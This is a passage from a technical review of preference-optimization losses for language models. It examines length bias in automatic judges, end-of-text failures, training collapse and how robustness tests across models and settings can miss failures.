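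The labels also affect length. When Meng and colleagues used a stronger reward model to rank Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers, the change in length under DPO went from -2% to +4%. Changes this small may partly be noise, but the larger ones show that responses can get much longer without the model collapsing.

### When the judge prefers long answers

For Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on UltraFeedback prompts, Li, Huzhang and colleagues report that DPO beat GPT-4's answers 51.5% of the time and SimPO did so 40.7% of the time. Correcting for length changes these figures to 48.1% and 47.6%, so nearly all of DPO's 11-point lead over SimPO came from its longer answers.

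Two human experts also compared the DPO and SimPO models' answers to 50 questions with the starting model's. The experts preferred DPO's answers 46% and 50% of the time, and SimPO's 56% and 54%. The sample is too small to rank the methods, and the experts agreed only weakly. But neither saw the large improvement for DPO that the automatic judge's scores had shown.

CPO sums log-probabilities without a reference model and adds an SFT term. In experiments by Meng and colleagues, it nearly doubled the length of Mistral-7B-Instruct's answers. Its AlpacaEval 2 win rate fell from 28.8% to 23.8% after correction for length. On Arena-Hard, which had no such correction, CPO scored 22.6% and SimPO scored 21.0%. The researchers suggest that Arena-Hard may favour long answers.

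The SimPO paper claims that SimPO's length-corrected win rate is consistently higher than its raw win rate, and cites this as a sign that the method exploits length very little. But for Mistral-7B-Instruct the corrected rate is lower, at 32.1% compared with 34.8%.

### Losses that control length

Several methods keep DPO's comparison with a reference model but change how much each token counts. In ordinary DPO every token has a weight of 1, so a 200-token answer has four times the total weight of a 50-token one. For that pair, SamPO counts only 50 randomly selected tokens from the longer answer, while LDDPO gives full weight to the longer answer's first 50 tokens and less to the rest. Li, Huzhang and colleagues propose OTPO, which gives both answers a total weight of 50. It gives more weight to tokens with a close counterpart in the other answer, which it finds using optimal transport, a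 way of matching two sets to minimise the total distance between matched items.

Most of OTPO's benefit seems to come from equalising the two answers' total weights. A simpler version gives every token in the longer answer the same reduced weight, 0.25 in this example. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it made answers 17% shorter than DPO's and raised the length-corrected win rate from 48.1% to 52.6%, compared with 53.4% for the full method. Without the fixed total, the corrected win rate fell to 26.4%, but answers were only 2% longer than the starting model's, so checking length would not have revealed the failure. The researchers attribute the drop to large swings in the total weight, which made the updates too aggressive.

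Li, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model*, modify SimPO instead. Their loss, LMPO, adds a margin that varies from pair to pair:

$$m = (1-p_w)\big[1-(p_w-p_l)^5\big], \qquad p(y)=\exp\left(\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{|y|}\cdot\frac{|y_w|+|y_l|}{2|y|}\right),$$

where $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the values of $p$ for the chosen and rejected answers. LMPO standardises $m$ and subtracts a multiple of it from the difference in average log-probability. For answers of 50 and 200 tokens that both average -1 nat, $p$ is 0.08 for the short answer and 0.54 for the long one. The margin is then 0.94 if the short answer is chosen and 0.46 if the long one is. LMPO therefore demands a bigger lead when the chosen answer is short and pushes harder on those pairs, which offsets a dataset's preference for long answers.

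On AlpacaEval 2, LMPO's answers were 12% to 25% shorter than SimPO's for three of four starting models and about the same length for the fourth. The two methods' length-corrected win rates were within 0.3 points of each other on three models. LMPO led by 3.2 points on the Mistral SFT model, but the SimPO rerun used for comparison scored 17.7%, well below the 21.5% that Meng and colleagues published. On Arena-Hard, the Llama-3 SFT model's answers were 27% longer with LMPO than with SimPO and scored 3 points higher, which may partly reflect the judge's bias towards longer answers.

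### When models fail to stop

A language model ends its answer by producing an end-of-text token. If that token loses probability, the model is more likely to keep writing after a complete answer. A model with a 90% chance of ending at each suitable stopping point will almost never pass ten of them in a row, but a model with a 20% chance will do so about 11% of the time. If the program always picks the most probable token, even a small drop can make the model continue every time, because end-of-text only has to fall just behind another token.

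*Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (Erfanian, Troncoso et al., 2026) studies a task in which a model sees the code before and after a gap and must write only the missing piece, so stopping at the right point is essential. Each training example pairs the developer's real code, as the chosen answer, with a rejected answer that looks plausible but contains an error, such as an invented method name. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct models on about 100,000 examples, using both answers for DPO and ORPO and only the chosen ones for SFT.

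The main test was Delulu, a benchmark of 1,950 such gaps. Exact match is the percentage of completions identical to the developer's code apart from spacing. Similarity measures how close a completion is to that code, from 0 to 1. The researchers also cut each completion to the number of lines in the correct answer to separate stopping errors from wrong code.

| Model | Measure | Start | SFT | DPO | ORPO |
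|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Exact match (%) | 45.9 | 58.7 | 13.3 | 59.7 |
| | Exact match after cutting (%) | 52.0 | 59.2 | 16.9 | 59.9 |
| | Similarity | 0.695 | 0.833 | 0.288 | 0.841 |
| | Similarity after cutting | 0.798 | 0.835 | 0.554 | 0.841 |
| 7B | Exact match (%) | 42.9 | 61.7 | 24.2 | 62.4 |
| | Exact match after cutting (%) | 48.8 | 61.8 | 25.8 | 62.4 |
| | Similarity | 0.628 | 0.852 | 0.362 | 0.856 |
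| | Similarity after cutting | 0.770 | 0.850 | 0.624 | 0.855 |

DPO scored 45 points below SFT at 3B and 37.5 points below it at 7B, while ORPO matched SFT. Erfanian and colleagues attribute DPO's failure to writing past the end of the gap. Cutting the surplus recovers about half of the difference in similarity, but only 3.6 and 1.6 points of exact match. Most of the completions were still wrong within the permitted number of lines, so writing too much explains only part of DPO's failure.

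Length exploitation is unlikely to explain the surplus, because the two answers in a pair usually differ by one name or argument and have similar lengths. This similarity may itself be the problem. DPO raises the probability of the end-of-text token after the chosen answer and lowers it after the rejected one, and the two changes may largely cancel because the preceding text is nearly the same. SFT only raises this probability, as does ORPO's SFT term. The starting models already tended to write too much, so DPO may have failed to correct a tendency that SFT and ORPO removed.

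The researchers write that DPO "collapses across the board", which overstates their results. On HumanEval-Infilling, which tests how well models fill gaps in Python code, the 3B model trained with DPO did better than the SFT model on all three parts. On randomly placed gaps, for example, it scored 47.2% against 41.7%. The 7B model did far worse than SFT there. The training settings may also have been unsuitable for DPO. The paper lists a single learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁶, which is five times the highest that Meng and colleagues tried for any method. It gives no value for DPO's $\beta$.

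In *TD-DPO*, Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026) connect the end-of-text token with repetition more directly. They trained three chat models for therapy dialogues with autistic children, in which the model should not go along with a child's wrong answer. After SFT on clinical dialogues, they then used DPO on 912 pairs of very short replies, averaging 16 characters for the chosen reply and 13 for the rejected one. According to GPT-4.1, DPO raised the share of replies that did not go along with a wrong answer from 58–64% to 79–87%.

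However, DPO also changed how likely the model was to stop where the reference replies end, and the probabilities of words shared by both replies in a pair. Both changes correlated with unusually long outputs and repetition. A lower probability of stopping would explain the long outputs, but a correlation can't show whether the drop came first. A model that has started to repeat itself may also become less likely to stop.

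Lai and colleagues reduced the problem by giving less weight to the words in the rejected reply that also appear in the preferred one, and more weight to the words that differ. OTPO does roughly the opposite by favouring tokens with a close match in the other reply, yet each method beat DPO in its own experiments. Which weighting works better may depend on whether the two replies in a pair differ by a few words or throughout.

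Long output can also be a result of collapse. A model stuck repeating one token usually continues until it reaches the length limit, whatever caused it to get stuck. Collapse can instead produce nearly empty answers, and averaging their lengths with those of long answers would hide them.

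## How is robustness across models and settings tested?

Researchers usually test a preference method by training a few starting models, tuning each method separately and comparing the best results on chat benchmarks. This can show that a method works on some models, but it gives little information about how often the method fails, because it covers few models and leaves out the settings that failed during tuning.

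### SimPO's evaluation grid

Meng and colleagues tested SimPO on four starting models: an SFT version and an instruction-tuned version of both Mistral and Llama 3. They trained these models with SimPO and eight other methods, tuned every method, and reported the best results on three benchmarks. They encourage other researchers to adopt this design.

| Benchmark | Questions | Judge's task |
|---|---|---|
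| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo compares the answer with its own |
| Arena-Hard | 500 | GPT-4 Turbo compares the answer with an older GPT-4's |
| MT-Bench | 80 | GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo rates the answer from 1 to 10 |

MT-Bench barely separates the methods. GPT-4 Turbo scored Llama-3-8B-Instruct at 6.9 before training and between 6.7 and 7.0 after training with each of the nine methods. On Arena-Hard, the nine trained models ranged from 25.8% to 33.8%. Meng and colleagues attribute the narrow spread on MT-Bench to its small number of questions and to rating each answer by itself.

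AlpacaEval 2 also reports a length-controlled win rate, because judges tend to favour long answers. It fits a logistic model to the judge's choices, with terms for the two models' quality, the difficulty of the question and the difference in answer length. It then sets the length term to zero and recomputes the win rate. Suppose the quality and difficulty terms add up to -0.4 for a trained model, and its longer answers add 0.6. The raw win rate is then $\sigma(0.2)$, or 55%, and the length-controlled win rate is $\sigma(-0.4)$, or 40%.

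Correcting for length reduced the measured gain of SimPO's best model, a version of Gemma-2-9B-it whose answers were 17% longer after training. Its raw win rate rose by 27.8 points, from 38.1% to 65.9%, but its length-controlled win rate rose by 21.3 points, from 51.1% to 72.4%. The trained model also moved up from 36th place to 25th on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous answers.

A length correction doesn't distinguish useful detail from padding, though, or detect broken text. None of the three benchmarks counts repetitive answers or checks whether the model stops at the right point.

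### Starting model and pairs change together

Meng and colleagues tested two kinds of starting model and two sources of pairs, but only two of the four combinations:

| Starting model | UltraFeedback's existing answers | The model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Their SFT version | Tested | Not tested |
| Instruction-tuned version | Not tested | Tested |

The labels also changed, because a ranking model called PairRM scored the models' own answers. The instruction-tuned models scored higher, which Meng and colleagues attribute to both better starting models and better pairs. Their design can't show how much each contributed.

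The same problem affects their tests of SimPO's parts. Setting the target margin $\gamma$ to zero lowered the Mistral SFT model's AlpacaEval 2 score by 4.7 points, but Mistral-7B-Instruct's by only 1.2. The margin may have helped the SFT model more because of the model itself or because of UltraFeedback's answers. Matrenok and colleagues avoided this problem for two models by testing each source of pairs with and without an extra round of SFT.

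### How easily a small test misses a failure

If a method collapses on a fraction $p$ of all models, the chance that none of $n$ independently chosen models collapses is $(1-p)^n$. For a method that collapses on one model in five, a test on four models misses the problem 41% of the time ($0.8^4$), and a test on fourteen misses it 4% of the time. To keep the chance of a miss below 5%, researchers would need 29 models if one in ten collapses and 59 if one in twenty does.

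If none of four tested models collapses, the true failure rate could still be as high as 53% at the 95% confidence level.

SimPO's four models aren't independent either, because they come from only two families. If all versions of a family collapsed or survived together, the grid would count as two models, and the chance of a miss would be 64%. The effective number is probably between two and four, because models from the same family can behave differently. In the survey by Li and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B survived training that collapsed two related models.

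A failure rate also depends on how long training lasts. In that survey, longer training raised the number of models known to have collapsed from six to 14, so a method can pass a short test but fail on the same models when training continues.

### Broader comparisons

Some studies use their compute to test more methods or settings instead of more models. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 algorithms in over 3,500 training runs. Each algorithm was tuned over 27 combinations of hyperparameters, with three values for each of three hyperparameters. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and answering prompts helpfully and harmlessly. DPO, IPO, GRPO, best-of-N cloning and versions of REINFORCE performed best.

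The study is less informative about offline collapse than its size suggests. It left out SimPO and ORPO, its version of DPO collected new preferences during training, and every run started from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. As Li points out, testing at one model size can't show whether rankings change with model size.

The judge was also weak. A 7-billion-parameter Gemma model compared each trained model with its starting model on 200 prompts, and Spangher and colleagues put its accuracy at 70%. If its errors are random, a true win rate of 60% would be measured as 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 54%. The standard error with 200 prompts is about 3.5 points, so that result would be hard to distinguish from an even split.

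Two of their observations are still useful for studying collapse. Some methods earned high rewards while repeating identical outputs, and comparing the rewards with win rates revealed this. The best DPO runs in all three experiments used a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, the lowest value in the search. An even lower rate might have worked better, so a search should extend beyond its original range when the best value lies at the edge.

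Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, tested how well a method performs when its settings are not the best ones. They trained Phi-3 Medium with DPO, SimPO and LN-DPO, a length-normalised version of DPO. The training and test prompts came from different safety and helpfulness datasets, and a reward model scored the answers. The experiments took about 86,000 GPU hours.

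At their best settings, DPO, LN-DPO and SimPO had average scores within 0.05 points of each other, and the best DPO model's answers beat the best SimPO model's on 47.5% of prompts. Ahrabian and colleagues then compared runs at the 75th percentile, meaning runs better than three-quarters of the settings tried, and DPO's win rate against SimPO fell to 44.3%. They call DPO's decline sharp, which seems strong for a loss of about 3 points, but SimPO and LN-DPO also did better than DPO in their plots of all the runs.

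However, for each learning rate and number of epochs, the listed ranges include 24 combinations of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ for SimPO but only five values of $\beta$ for DPO. A larger search tends to find a higher top score even when the settings make no real difference. If the scores were random draws from one normal distribution, the best of 24 would average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of five about 1.2. Percentiles are less sensitive to the size of the search, which is a good reason to report them.

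Ahrabian and colleagues also found that a small distance from the starting model can be misleading. DPO stayed closer to it than SimPO did once they included the top 10% of runs, but only because many DPO runs had hardly learned anything. Because they limited answers to 256 tokens, they would have missed any model that kept writing far beyond that.

The best settings can differ between starting models too. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) tuned SimPO's learning rate separately on two SFT models, with $\beta$ and $\gamma$ held fixed, and selected 8 × 10⁻⁶ for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 10⁻⁶ for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. The two search ranges didn't overlap, so the search doesn't show how well either model would have done at the other's rate. Still, the eightfold difference suggests that using one rate for every model would test the choice of rate as much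 as the method.

### Why training metrics mislead

The least compute-intensive way to monitor preference training is to measure ranking accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the model scores the chosen answer above the rejected one. The model scores existing answers instead of writing new ones, so ranking accuracy can't be used to tell whether the model's own writing has broken down.

Li and colleagues compared ranking accuracy with the judgements of two outside reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2 and ArmoRM. Each of 17 runs from Llama-2-7B answered 300 held-out UltraFeedback prompts, and the reward models compared these answers with the base model's. Five of the runs show the pattern:

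| Run | Ranking accuracy | Preferred to base (Skywork) | Preferred to base (ArmoRM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, LoRA, 3 passes | 63% | 68% | 67% |
| SimPO, LoRA, 3 passes | 67% | 7% | 3% |
| Per-token ranking, LoRA | 68% | 25% | 6% |
| Per-token ranking, all parameters | 70% | 24% | 45% |
| SimPO, all parameters, 9 passes | 76% | 7% | 4% |

Across all 17 runs, the rank correlation between ranking accuracy and win rate was -0.78 for Skywork and -0.79 for ArmoRM, where -1 would mean opposite orders. The runs share one base model and one dataset, and several use nearly the same loss, so they amount to fewer than 17 independent tests. Part of the correlation arises because models trained with DPO ranked pairs less accurately than those trained with SimPO but produced better answers.

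Higher ranking accuracy may accompany better answers up to a point, after which answers get worse as accuracy keeps rising. In runs that started from SFT models, Meng and colleagues found that models trained with SimPO ranked held-out pairs more accurately than those trained with DPO and also wrote better answers. When they increased $\gamma$, ranking accuracy kept rising, but the AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose and then fell.

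The margin doesn't provide a safe stopping point either. In the longest runs by Li and colleagues, a single token began to absorb much of the lost probability at margins of 13 to 27 nats per token in OLMo-3-7B but 44 to 59 in OLMo-2-7B, so a limit that suits OLMo-2-7B could be far too late for OLMo-3-7B.

Counting repetition in the samples can also miss failures, because diffuse degradation shows up only as low probability under the base model. Measuring probability alone can miss repetition, because the next word of a loop is easy to predict. Samples from the runs that collapsed into repetition were quite probable under the base model, so a test needs both checks.

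The results also depend on how the model generates text. Always picking the most probable token makes repetition more likely. With this setting, the Llama-2 base model repeated itself on 27% of prompts before any further training. A repetition rate is therefore hard to interpret without the starting model's rate under the same generation settings.

Outside judges are also models, and they can misjudge some outputs. The fourth run in the table had collapsed onto the space character, yet ArmoRM scored its output higher than the base model's on 45% of prompts, and Skywork did so on 24%. Both judges have some use, since they scored the dataset's chosen answers higher than the base model's on at least 95% of prompts. But they can be unreliable on the kind of text that a collapse test needs to catch, so people should also read some of the samples.

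### A test plan

A stronger test would use 14 separately pretrained models, each before and after the same round of SFT. Each version would be trained separately on two sets of preference pairs for the same prompts, one from a public dataset and one generated by that version. The same reward model would label both sets. With DPO, SimPO and ORPO, this gives 14 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 168 combinations of starting model, pairs and method.

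The researchers would test each combination with the same number of settings, chosen in advance to cover learning rate, training length and the method's own hyperparameters. With eight settings, tuning would take 1,344 runs. They would pick the best setting by judging new samples on validation prompts, preferably with a different model from the one that labelled the pairs. Repeating the selected setting with two more seeds would add 336 runs, for a total of 1,680. That is about half as many as Spangher and colleagues made, although larger models would need more compute per run.

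The repeats should cover successes as well as failures, because rerunning only the bad results would make the method look safer than it is. Even with three seeds, a combination that fails on one seed in five will show no failures about half the time. The researchers should also confirm that changing the seed changes the data order, which it did not do in Li's first runs.

An average across models can hide a collapse. If nine models gain 10 points and a tenth loses 40, the average still rises by 5. The results should therefore include the worst change for each method, the number of models that collapsed and the share of settings that left a model worse than it started. The last figure is useful to developers who can do only one or two runs.

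Every run needs the same measurements before training, at several checkpoints and at the end:

| Measure | How to take it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen answers' log-probability | Per token, on held-out pairs | Likelihood displacement |
| Sample quality | Two outside judges, plus people reading a random sample | Worse answers, including fluent ones |
| Task accuracy | Strict and lenient scoring | Lost ability, as distinct from a wrong format |
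| Repetition | Counts of repeated phrases and of variants of one word | Generation collapse |
| Improbability of samples | Log-probability under the starting model | Strings of unrelated words |
| Length | Full distribution, with empty answers counted separately | Padding and nearly empty answers |
| Stopping | End-of-text probability, plus some samples with a much higher token limit | Running on, or a well after the answer |

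Researchers should decide what counts as a failure before they see the results. With 300 prompts, a win rate has a margin of error of almost 6 points, so a 34% win rate against the starting model is good evidence of damage, but 47% isn't.

The common-mode offset may give an earlier warning than any of these measures. Li and colleagues looked at the eight tokens that the offset boosted most at each checkpoint. In seven of nine collapsing models, the eventual well token joined this group up to 1,200 steps before it took over. They found this by looking back at finished runs, so the false-alarm rate is still unknown.
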